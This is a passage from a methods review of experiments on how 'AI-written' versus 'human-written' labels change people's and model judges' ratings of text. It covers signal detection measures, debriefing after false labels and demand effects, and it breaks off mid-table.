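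The effect of an AI label also depends on what researchers measure. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), an experiment with 654 people, the label lowered ratings of a story but not the time people spent reading it or the amount they were willing to pay. The notice in Wang and colleagues' study lowered perceived accuracy and interest in basic income but did not change support for the policy. In the American study, support rose by 9.4 points after a message with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label, differences small enough to be due to chance. Lower ratings are therefore weak evidence that a label will change what people buy or support.

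### When readers choose between two texts

The effects look much larger when readers compare texts side by side. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared human texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B and chose the more readable Wikipedia introduction, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument.

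In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each saw five pairs and chose the passage from each that better matched the named style. Haverals and Martin also gave the same task to 13 language models.

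| Share choosing the AI text | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, readability | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points | 51.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points | 57.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points | 52.4% |
| Haverals and Martin, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points | 54.7% |
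| Haverals and Martin, models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points | 47.0% |

The shift is the share under reversed labels minus the share under true labels, and the midpoint is the average of the two. If the labels have equal effects in both directions, the midpoint shows what readers would choose without them, and in every row it is within 3 points of the unlabelled result. So readers had at most a mild preference for either text, and the labels affected their choices much more than that preference did.

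Zhu and colleagues summarise their result as a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled human, which is easy to misread. In the readability task, the share choosing the human text rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with true ones, an increase of 16 percentage points, or a relative increase of about a third. The unlabelled condition is also flawed because workers had to guess which text was human before stating a preference, and the two answers were related. The comparison between true and reversed labels doesn't have this problem.

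It isn't clear why the workers followed the labels so much more closely than Haverals and Martin's participants did. Someone paid 42 to 60 cents a task has a reason to decide quickly, and relying on a label saves time. Haverals and Martin's participants decided faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds compared with about 116 without them. Their task was also more specific. A reader can check whether a passage fits a named style, but "better" is harder to check, so a label can influence that judgment more. Neither study tested these explanations.

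### Model judges follow labels too

All 13 models in Haverals and Martin's study shifted more than people did on average. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and they chose the AI text 39.9% of the time with true labels and 65.7% with reversed ones. Individual models reversed their choice between the two conditions in 32.5% of cases. Some reversals would happen anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice, but the net shift of 26 points means roughly 29% of the choices moved toward the text with the human label and only about 3% moved away from it.

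One exercise prohibited the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's version used the letter nine times and the human version never used it. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when it was mislabelled, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 under the true label, but the numbers are too small to draw a firm conclusion from that drop.

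The models were available by mid-2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Precautions take little effort either way, so researchers who use a model judge should remove every author's name from its input, then run a sample with swapped labels to see whether the scores change.

### One label or a mixture

Side-by-side comparisons may produce larger effects partly because every reader sees both labels. In Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb study, the AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, a result the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Readers are more inclined to sort texts into two kinds when they see a mixture, because they can compare one label with the other.

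A penalty doesn't require a mixture, since Raj and colleagues found one among readers who each rated a single sample. But a mixture could easily make a small penalty larger. Mitrevska and colleagues describe research on warning labels in which items without a warning gained credibility when others carried one. So a text with no label isn't neutral in a mixed set, because readers may take the missing label as a sign that a person wrote it.

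Whether each reader should see one label or a mixture depends on what the study is about. Someone scrolling through a news feed sees labelled and unlabelled posts together, so a study of news feeds should use a mixture. A patient usually gets one leaflet and should see one label. To find out how much the mixture matters, researchers can randomly assign some readers to see a single label throughout and others to see both. If the instructions don't mention the mixture, responses to each reader's first text also give a partial answer, because the reader has not yet seen the other label.

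### What the label says

A label often conveys more than whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Haverals and Martin used the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The first names a celebrated writer, while the second names a product and adds the word "generated". Readers who preferred the passage labelled human may simply have trusted Queneau's reputation.

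Haverals and Martin tested other wordings, but only on the model judges. The models still favoured the human label when the labels were "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI", and when they were just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". This suggests that Queneau's name doesn't explain the models' bias. Because people weren't tested with these wordings, it's unclear how much of their 13.7-point bias came from his name.

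Other label pairs are more evenly matched but still not neutral. Todasco and Cesare used the labels "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" and "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". Gallegos and colleagues described both authors as policy experts. Matching the authors' prestige makes the comparison fairer, but it changes what the study tests, because real AI labels seldom call the system an expert. Calling the AI an expert could remove a penalty that a plainer label would reveal.

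Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT in their labels because many people in 2024 had little idea what generative AI was, but they acknowledge that the effect may partly reflect opinions of ChatGPT. A study of AI labels in general should use a general phrase, or rotate several product names and check that the results agree.

For a study of attitudes to authorship, "Written by a person" and "Written by an AI system" are good starting labels because they are phrased the same way and contain no praise for either author. A study of a planned disclosure rule should use the exact wording, size and position that the rule requires.

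### What readers assume when there is no label

Many studies compare text labelled as AI-written with unlabelled text. This comparison makes sense for a publisher or regulator, because most disclosure rules would leave human text unmarked. It is less useful as a baseline for measuring attitudes, because readers guess for themselves who wrote the unlabelled text. When Gallegos and colleagues asked readers of unlabelled messages who had written them, 39% said a person, 31% said AI and the rest were unsure.

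Suppose readers who think AI wrote a text rate it 0.5 points lower than readers who think a person did, and that unsure readers fall halfway between. With these proportions, the unlabelled text already loses

0.31 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.23 points

An AI label that everyone believes lowers ratings by 0.5 points, while a human label that everyone believes does not lower them. The measured AI penalty is therefore 0.5 against text labelled human, but only 0.27 against unlabelled text, because some readers already suspect that AI wrote the unlabelled text. If suspicion grows until 60% of readers assume AI wrote it and 20% are unsure, the unlabelled text loses 0.35 points and the measured penalty falls to 0.15, even though readers dislike AI as much as before. Studies from different years may disagree for this reason alone.

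Leaving out the label can also change the page in other ways. Todasco and Cesare removed the whole author line for their unlabelled readers, and they point out that a line such as "Author: Anonymous" would have kept the layout the same. If the budget allows, a study should include groups with the AI label, the human label and no label, and ask the unlabelled group who they think wrote the text.

### Labels that readers miss or doubt

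A label can only change the opinion of someone who reads it. In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, published in *Applied Psychology: Health and Well-Being*, Hedrih (2026) reported on a German online experiment with short nutrition texts. The AI label made no meaningful difference to the ratings, but only about 42% of the people shown it later reported that the text had mentioned a source. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the figure as 41.5% and the sample as 774 people.

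Readers who miss a label dilute its average effect, just as readers who don't believe it do:

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice

If the label lowers the average score by 0.05 points and 42% of readers notice it, the effect on those readers is 0.05 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.12 points. This calculation assumes that the label has no effect on readers who don't notice it. The 0.05 is only an example, since the experiment found no clear effect.

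That assumption fails if someone reads the label, thinks less of the text and then forgets the label before being asked about it. If 60% actually noticed the label, the effect on them is only 0.08. Dividing also increases the uncertainty in proportion, so an unclear result stays unclear. An average effect of 0.05 with a margin of 0.10 becomes 0.12 with a margin of 0.24.

Comparing only the readers who noticed the AI label with everyone who saw no label would undo the random assignment. In the nutrition experiment, readers who noticed the source tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, and such people might rate a nutrition text differently whatever its label.

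Where the label appears matters a good deal, because readers can miss it. Wang and colleagues put their notice after the article and asked four questions, none of them about the notice, so nobody knows how many readers missed it. Todasco and Cesare put the author's name directly above the story, but 43 of their 300 recruits (14.3%) couldn't identify the named author afterwards. All but one of the 43 correctly answered a question about the story. Gallegos and colleagues made their label very hard to miss by asking readers to pick one of ten numbered AI models, or one of ten experts, before showing them the message.

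Readers may also notice a label and not believe it. In the American study, 94.6% of readers with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label counted as believing it. AI had written all the messages, so the human label was false, and fewer readers believed it. Both figures may be too high, because readers counted as believing the label if they named the stated author or said they had not wondered who wrote the message until asked. The team excluded 29 readers from the AI-label group for failing this check. That is about 5.4% of a third of the sample, which would leave 94.6%, so that figure seems to include readers who had merely not thought about who wrote the message.

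A manipulation check therefore needs two questions, both asked after the ratings. The first, "What did the page say about the author?", tests whether readers noticed the label, and its answer options should include "It did not say". The second, "Who do you think wrote this text?", tests whether they believed it. Every group should get both questions, including the one with no label, because some people will report a source that the page never named. The analysis plan should state how to handle readers who fail the check, and this should be decided before the study begins.

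### False labels and debriefing

Assigning labels at random means telling some participants the wrong author. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is minimal because the false label is brief and harmless, and that the study would not work if participants knew the real authors. This is reasonable for summaries and Wikipedia introductions, but less convincing for medical advice, because a participant who believes a doctor wrote the text may later act on it.

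Researchers can reduce the deception by using only true labels or none, as Parshakov and colleagues did, but then they can't directly compare an AI label with a human label on the same text. Warning participants that some labels may be wrong would be more honest, but it would also make them doubt the true ones.

If the study needs false labels, an ethics committee should approve them first, and participants should learn the truth at the end. Gallegos and colleagues first described their study as a public opinion survey, then disclosed its purpose and the true author after the last question. The explanation has to come after the manipulation check, or it will give away the answers. Researchers should tell participants who wrote each text, explain why they hid this, and let participants withdraw their answers. They should also correct any mistakes in the texts, including those they planted,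 because knowing the real author won't tell participants which claims were wrong.

People who leave early also need the explanation. In the American study, 74 people started the survey but didn't finish. They won't see an explanation on the last page, so researchers should also send it through the recruitment site.

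## Crossing the label with correct and incorrect text

An AI label can lower the scores readers give a text in two ways. Readers may read more carefully and notice more mistakes, or they may believe everything a little less. When a platform labels AI text to protect people from errors, the aim is more careful reading.

Researchers can't tell these reactions apart if all their texts are correct. Wang and colleagues showed a single article, with no false version for comparison. In the German nutrition experiment, a nutrition scientist screened every text for quality because the researchers did not want to spread misinformation. They acknowledge in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* that labels might matter more for poor texts.

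A crossed design fills the gap by putting every label on both correct and incorrect versions of the same texts. Each reader sees only one version of a given text, but sees both correct and incorrect texts overall. Shekar and colleagues' third experiment used this design but relied on accuracy grades that were in doubt.

### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose readers call each claim true or false. Two percentages then describe how they did: H, the share of true claims they call true, and F, the share of false claims they call true. (Researchers often call F the false alarm rate. It is not the same as the false alarm rate for seeded errors, which counted correct claims that raters marked as wrong.)

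Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, converts H and F into two measures. In this model, each claim seems more or less plausible to the reader, true claims seem more plausible on average, and the reader calls a claim true if its plausibility passes a cutoff. Discrimination, written d' ("d prime"), is the distance in plausibility between the average true claim and the average false one. Response bias, written c, measures where the reader puts the cutoff.

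d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets usually call this function NORM.S.INV. A d' of 0 means readers can't tell true claims from false ones. A negative c means they lean towards calling claims true, and a positive c means they lean towards calling them false.

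In an invented study, readers without a label call 80% of true claims and 40% of false claims true.

d' = z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

c = −[0.84 + (−0.25)] ÷ 2 = −0.29

With an AI label, belief in the true claims falls to 69%. A study that used only correct text would stop there and report a penalty of 11 points. What that penalty means depends on the false claims:

| | H | F | d' | c |
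|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| AI label, readers only more suspicious | 69% | 27% | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| AI label, readers more discerning | 69% | 10% | 1.78 | 0.39 |
| AI label, readers less discerning | 69% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.12 |

In the second row, d' is almost unchanged while c rises from −0.29 to 0.06, so the readers have become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

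The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for d' because it depends on how many of the claims are true. If half the claims are true, the same suspicious readers are right 71% of the time with the label and 70% without it. If 90% are true, the label lowers their accuracy from 78% to 69%. If only 10% are true, the label raises it from 62% to 73%. Researchers could make the same label look harmful or helpful by changing the proportion of true claims.

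A reader who calls all 8 true claims true has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every reader's number of "true" answers and 1 to the number of claims, which here gives 8.5 ÷ 9 = 94%. Many studies collect ratings instead of verdicts. In those studies, the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect texts can roughly replace d', as long as the scores are equally spread out under each label. A label that lowers both averages equally changes only the readers' bias.

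### True and false news

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label made readers suspicious. They showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them false. Each story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the rest rated how willing they would be to share them.

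When every AI headline carried a label, accuracy ratings for those headlines fell by 0.21 points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines across both kinds of rating, and human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI were also rated lower. Without labels, true headlines scored 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones, and labeling left that gap roughly unchanged.

Altay and Gilardi also labelled false headlines as "False" for one group, which lowered those headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.58 points. That label helps readers tell true headlines from false ones because it appears only on false headlines. An AI label can't do this unless AI headlines are more often false, and in the experiment they were not.

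*Echoes of Doubt* reports the same pattern in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults that used short videos instead of labels. Some participants watched videos explaining how people can use generative AI to make political disinformation or art. They then called more news false, but a signal detection analysis showed no improvement in telling true news from false.

More recent experiments suggest that labels can make people worse at telling true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested posts that combined an image with a short caption, so its results may not carry over to plain text. In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 posts. Half the captions were true and half the images were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on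 every AI image, and a third group saw labels of which one in three was wrong.

Discrimination (d') was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. Both figures are low, since an unbiased reader with a d' of 0.47 would be right about 59% of the time. The difference between them is tiny and barely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that labels reduced discrimination, though it is better evidence that they did not help.

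The average response bias did not clearly change either, which might suggest that people ignored the labels. They did not. Compared with the group without labels, they rejected more claims that came with AI images, whether the claims were true or false, and they accepted more of the false claims that came with human-made images. In effect they treated the label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated c over all the posts together, where the two shifts pull in opposite directions and can cancel out. When readers see a mixture of labelled and unlabelled items, researchers should calculate c separately for each kind. (Altay and Gilardi looked for extra belief in unlabelled headlines and found none, so this side effect may depend on the material.)

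In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Four gave correct information about food and health, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Lin and Zhang randomly added a red warning to posts saying that the text was AI-generated. The warning lowered 433 readers' credibility ratings of the correct posts by about 0.2 points out of 5 and raised their ratings of the misleading ones, which narrowed the gap between the two.

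The choice of posts may partly explain the odd result that a warning made false posts more believable. Lin and Zhang kept misleading posts that test readers had scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and correct posts that had scored above 3.5. If the warning only made readers less sure of themselves, it would pull the scores for both kinds towards the middle of the scale. The study used only eight posts, so the result may also depend on a few unusual ones.

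### Faulty arguments under a human label

*Label Over Logic?*, by Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues, tested how people judge faulty reasoning rather than factual errors. In January 2026, the researchers recruited 505 Americans and had each read 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from a few cases or a claim that something must be right because it is traditional. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

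The researchers either told each participant that all the comments had the same kind of author or told them nothing about authorship. They used four labels, two of them for mixed authorship.

| What participants were told | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Written by a human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
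| Written by AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Fallacious comments scored almost a full point higher when participants thought a human was the main author. Researchers who tested only sound comments would have concluded that labels make no difference.

This looks more like credulity towards a human author than aversion to AI. Fallacious comments scored 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas the human label moved scores away from the unlabelled baseline. Aversion to AI should have pulled scores for AI-labelled comments below those for unlabelled ones.

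One objection is that readers of unlabelled comments make their own guesses about the author, so the baseline could in effect be a second AI group. This would be true only if nearly all of them guessed AI. If many had assumed a human author, and the human label works by creating that belief, unlabelled fallacies should have scored between 2.53 (AI label) and 3.35 (human label). They scored 2.40, which is below the score under the AI label.

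General goodwill towards human authors doesn't explain the figures well either. It should have raised the scores of sound comments too, and at 3.8 out of 5 they had room to rise. Participants seem to have stopped looking for flaws. Those who saw either label that put a human first took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. In signal detection terms, the human label mainly reduced discrimination between sound and flawed comments.

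The interaction between label and fallacy, or how much the label changed the gap, was extremely large. Its partial eta squared, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over, was 0.44. Researchers conventionally call 0.14 large, and Nahar and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an interaction of about 0.01.

This effect is far out of line with the rest of the field, so it needs replication before anyone relies on its size. By comparison, Altay and Gilardi's AI label moved accuracy ratings by about a fifth of a point on a longer scale. The task may explain some of the difference. Participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and the instructions told them outright who had written each comment. Half the comments were faulty, which is probably more than in ordinary discussions. Fallacies are also hard to spot, and according to the source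 of the comments, even expert annotators often disagreed about them, so the reference standard is less firm than a result sheet.

The comments came from an existing collection that people had written with AI assistance, so the experiment did not measure a source effect, and only one of the four labels was accurate. The sound and fallacious comments on a story were separate comments, not two versions of one text, so they could differ in more than their logic. Such differences can affect the size of the gap under every label, but they can't explain why the gap was so much smaller under some labels, since people read the same comments under all of them.

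Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to three model judges: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Gap between sound and fallacious comments | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.47 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The labels didn't change any of the three models' gaps between scores for sound and fallacious comments by more than chance could explain. But without labels, people separated sound comments from fallacious ones more widely than any of the models did. GPT-5.2 scored sound comments 0.27 points lower and fallacious ones 0.25 points lower under the AI label than under the human label. Those differences are too small to be sure of, but they are consistent with a mild bias against text labeled as AI that doesn't improve the model's ability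 to tell sound comments from fallacious ones.

Haverals and Martin's models did follow labels, so model judges can be influenced by them. Their models compared two passages with both labels shown, whereas these models judged the logic of one comment at a time.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Before chatbots became common, medical researchers varied both the label on advice and its correctness, and they also recorded how people used it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were correct and two were incorrect. Human experts had prepared all of them, but half the physicians read that the advice came from an AI system, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

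Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, roughly half the penalty they gave wrong advice. The label lowered ratings by a similar amount for right and wrong advice, so here too it seems to have made readers more suspicious without making them more careful. The other physicians showed no clear penalty for the label.

The label made no clear difference to the diagnoses. Both groups diagnosed far more accurately with correct advice than with incorrect advice, whichever label it carried. Among the non-radiologists, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 28% of the radiologists. The radiologists followed advice labelled as AI's about as often as advice labelled as a colleague's, although their ratings alone would have suggested that they were wary of AI.

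A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), used only correct advice. This time the label had no clear effect on the quality ratings, but physicians diagnosed somewhat more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. They may have studied the X-rays more carefully, or they may just have been more willing to agree with AI, which would make them less accurate when the advice is wrong. Because the study included no wrong advice, its data fit both explanations.

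### When is it reasonable to use the label?

A reader who can't check a claim has good reason to consider where it came from, just as people trust a timetable from the railway company over one from a stranger. A label effect is therefore not necessarily a bias, though researchers often describe it as one.

Suppose 5% of the claims in human-written leaflets are false, compared with 20% in AI-written ones. Before judging a claim for themselves, readers should give it a 95% chance of being true if a person wrote it and an 80% chance if AI did. A label effect of exactly 15 percentage points would then be justified.

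If readers now use their own judgment, which is about as good as that of the unlabelled readers in the earlier example, 20% of true claims and 60% of false claims seem wrong to them. Out of 1,000 claims by AI, 800 are true and 200 are false, so 160 true claims and 120 false claims seem wrong.

chance that an AI claim is true although it seems wrong = 160 ÷ (160 + 120) = 57%

For human-written text, 190 of the 950 true claims and 30 of the 50 false ones seem wrong, so a claim that seems wrong has a 190 ÷ 220 = 86% chance of being true. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for a reader who looks the claim up in a reliable record and gets the right answer 99% of the time.

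| What the reader knows about the claim | Chance it is true, human-written | Chance it is true, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Only who wrote it | 95% | 80% |
| It seems right | 97% | 89% |
| It seems wrong | 86% | 57% |
| The record confirms it | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| The record contradicts it | 16% | 4% |

The label matters most when a claim seems doubtful. A reader who wants to be at least 70% sure should accept a doubtful claim from a person and reject the same claim from AI. So even perfectly rational readers could give similar scores to good text under both labels and very different scores to text that looks flawed. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* showed much the same pattern, which alone doesn't prove that they were irrational.

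Readers who use the label will be misled if they assume the wrong error rates. Suppose only 5% of the claims in AI leaflets are false. A doubtful AI claim is then true 86% of the time, and readers who still assume 20% will reject a lot of sound advice. Readers can easily get the rates wrong, because the rates differ between models and subjects, and some readers may be relying on their memory of a chatbot they tried years ago. They may also misunderstand the label. In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi explained to some readers what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no clear effect when readers learned that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered scores when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and lowered them about as much when they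 got no explanation. Without an explanation, readers evidently assume that AI did everything, which is often untrue.

It is also a mistake to let the label change a verdict on something the reader has already checked. Once a reliable record has confirmed or contradicted a claim, who wrote it should make almost no difference. This is the stronger argument against the participants in *Label Over Logic?*. Everything they needed to judge an argument was on the page, and who wrote it doesn't affect whether it contains a fallacy. People who saw no label marked the faulty comments down heavily, so those who saw the human label could presumably have done so too. The case against the radiologists is less clear. They had the X-ray, but X-rays can be hard to read, and a radiologist who is unsure has some reason to consider where a second opinion came from.

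A crossed experiment alone can't show whether readers are wrong to use labels, because the researchers make the labels uninformative by putting each one on as many correct texts as incorrect ones. Relying on labels can then only add errors, even if it works well elsewhere. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough social media posts on fact-checking sites that used AI images to illustrate true claims, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Because those sites mostly cover falsehoods, this shortage is weak evidence about ordinary news feeds. Still, people who distrust posts with AI images may be right more often in their own feeds than they were in the study.

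To get closer to an answer, researchers can ask readers after the ratings how many claims out of 100 they expect to be false in human-written and AI-written texts, then compare the answers with fact-checked samples of both. They can also give a random half of the readers the reference standard to consult while judging. If the label effect disappears for those readers, the others were probably using the label in place of a check they could not make. If it remains, the label is affecting their verdicts even when they can check the facts.

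## Controlling what raters expect

Scores can be affected by expectations other than what readers assume about AI's error rate. A rater of hospital leaflets may expect poor work because a chatbot once gave her bad advice. The study itself may raise her expectations, for instance if its instructions describe the model as "state of the art". Or she may guess that the researchers want the AI to do well and score it generously to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect.

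Blinding and random assignment deal with the opinions that raters bring with them. Researchers can also reword what they tell raters, or vary it to see what effect it has. Raters' wish to please the researchers is harder to deal with, because raters can pick up clues about what the researchers want from the whole procedure, including the order of the questions.

### One model under three descriptions

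Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, measured how a model's description affects people's opinion of it. Each of 162 American online workers used one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. They first saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a stronger model for another third (the "oversold" group), and a weaker one for the rest (the "undersold" group).

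Participants then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the tasks.

| Mean rating before use | Undersold | Accurate description | Oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (out of 5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 |
| Intelligence (out of 7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 |

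After the tasks, the undersold group had raised its ratings and the oversold group had lowered them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed without closing, but they give no statistical test of the remaining gap. The design does support their claim, because the strongest models can't be oversold, and so the oversold group had weaker models on average. If ratings had followed ability alone, the undersold group should have finished ahead.

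They also report giving the first questionnaires before the page with the description. If so, the page could not have caused the first gap, which may have arisen by chance and then narrowed, as chance differences tend to do. But chance would produce a gap as large as the one for intelligence only about once in 1,000 studies, so an error in the write-up is more likely.

The description also changed how people worked on the letter task. Participants given the description that oversold the model sent more and shorter messages, and their phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. That task always came last, so the effect may have grown with time or may be specific to open-ended tasks.

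GPT-5 scored the finished work. Each step up to a stronger model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description raised it by 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.38. This is no clear difference, but an effect nearly as large as that of a stronger model remains possible.

Finally, Morabito and colleagues examined what correlated with a change in a participant's impression. The figures below are standardised coefficients, which in this analysis equal correlations.

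| | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| The participant gained confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

They conclude that experience drives changes in impression and output does not.

### What a noisy quality score can hide

That conclusion depends on how well GPT-5 measured quality. To check, three people scored 54 pieces of work from each task without knowing the model or the description.

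| Correlation | Pictures | Job messages | Funny phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Between GPT-5 and the average of three people | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expected between a fourth person and that average | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues compare the averages of the top two rows, 0.298 and 0.301, and find that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This comparison favors GPT-5, because the average of three people's ratings varies less than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to agree with. The bottom row, calculated from the top one, corrects for this by estimating how well a fourth person would agree with that average. GPT-5 agreed with it better than a fourth person would have on pictures, but less than half as well as a fourth person would have on the two writing tasks.

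Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the measure and what it should measure

The average of three people is also imperfect. After correcting for that, GPT-5's scores correlate at about 0.23 with quality on each writing task and 0.71 on the pictures. Suppose the true correlation between quality and change in impression is 0.50, as strong as the one for met expectations. On a writing task, the study would then observe

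0.50 × 0.23 = 0.12

With 162 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 could easily be chance, so a strong relationship would look like none. Errors in the impression ratings would weaken the measured correlation further.

Morabito and colleagues used the average over all three tasks, which is more reliable because of the pictures. If the tasks count equally and quality on one is unrelated to quality on the others, the overall score correlates at about 0.39 with true quality. The 95% intervals for the published correlations of −0.01 and 0.11 reach up to about 0.14 and 0.26. Dividing these upper limits by 0.39 gives 0.37 and 0.67, so quality may still have had a moderate or even strong influence on opinions. These figures are rough because there were only 54 pieces per task.

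The effect of the description on first impressions still holds because it doesn't involve the quality scores. The link between met expectations and changed impressions also holds, but the same person reported both in one session, and general satisfaction could explain both. The finding that stronger models led to better work holds up fairly well, since random error makes differences harder to detect but doesn't favour either side. However, GPT-5 was one of the six models and may have scored its own work too highly. The data can't support the claim that output quality didn't matter to people's impressions.

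The design is still worth copying for finished texts. Some raters could read that a set of leaflets came from "our most accurate system", and others that the same leaflets came from "an early prototype". Comparing the scores given under these false descriptions would show how much expectation alone changes them. The effect may differ in size from the one in Morabito and colleagues' study, because people who only read texts may react differently from people who work with a model.

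### How far do raters try to please?

The evidence on demand effects is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. Responses moved towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect varied widely. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average shift would be about 0.2 points, slightly more than the AI-label penalty that Wang and colleagues found for a news article.

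In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson found much less cause for concern in online surveys. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to give the expected answers had no consistent effect. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays Sood's objection that the participants may not have been paying attention. If he is right, the result offers little reassurance to a team whose raters are five physicians who read every word and know the researchers.

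Raters' wish to please the researchers distorts a comparison only if it affects the groups differently. If every rater adds 0.2 points to every text, the differences between groups stay the same. Raters who see only one label will find it harder than those who see both to guess that the study compares labels.

A neutral cover story gives raters fewer clues about the hypothesis. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, advertised their study as a survey on the quality and impression of written messages. An advertisement that mentions AI may also attract people with strong opinions about it. The case for a cover story is indirect, since it rests on the research above, which suggests that knowing the hypothesis shifts answers by between zero and a few tenths of a standard deviation. But a cover story has little downside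 if an ethics committee agrees and participants learn the truth afterwards.

After the last score, raters should also answer an open question: "What do you think this study was about?" The answers show whether raters believed the cover story. A rater who guessed the hypothesis may not have acted on it, so the answers are a poor reason to exclude anyone.

The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that researchers can bound them where doubts remain. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, do this by creating demand on purpose. In a hypothetical labelling study, researchers would tell some readers that they expect high scores and others that they expect low ones.

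| Mean score out of 5 | Told to expect high scores | Told to expect low scores |
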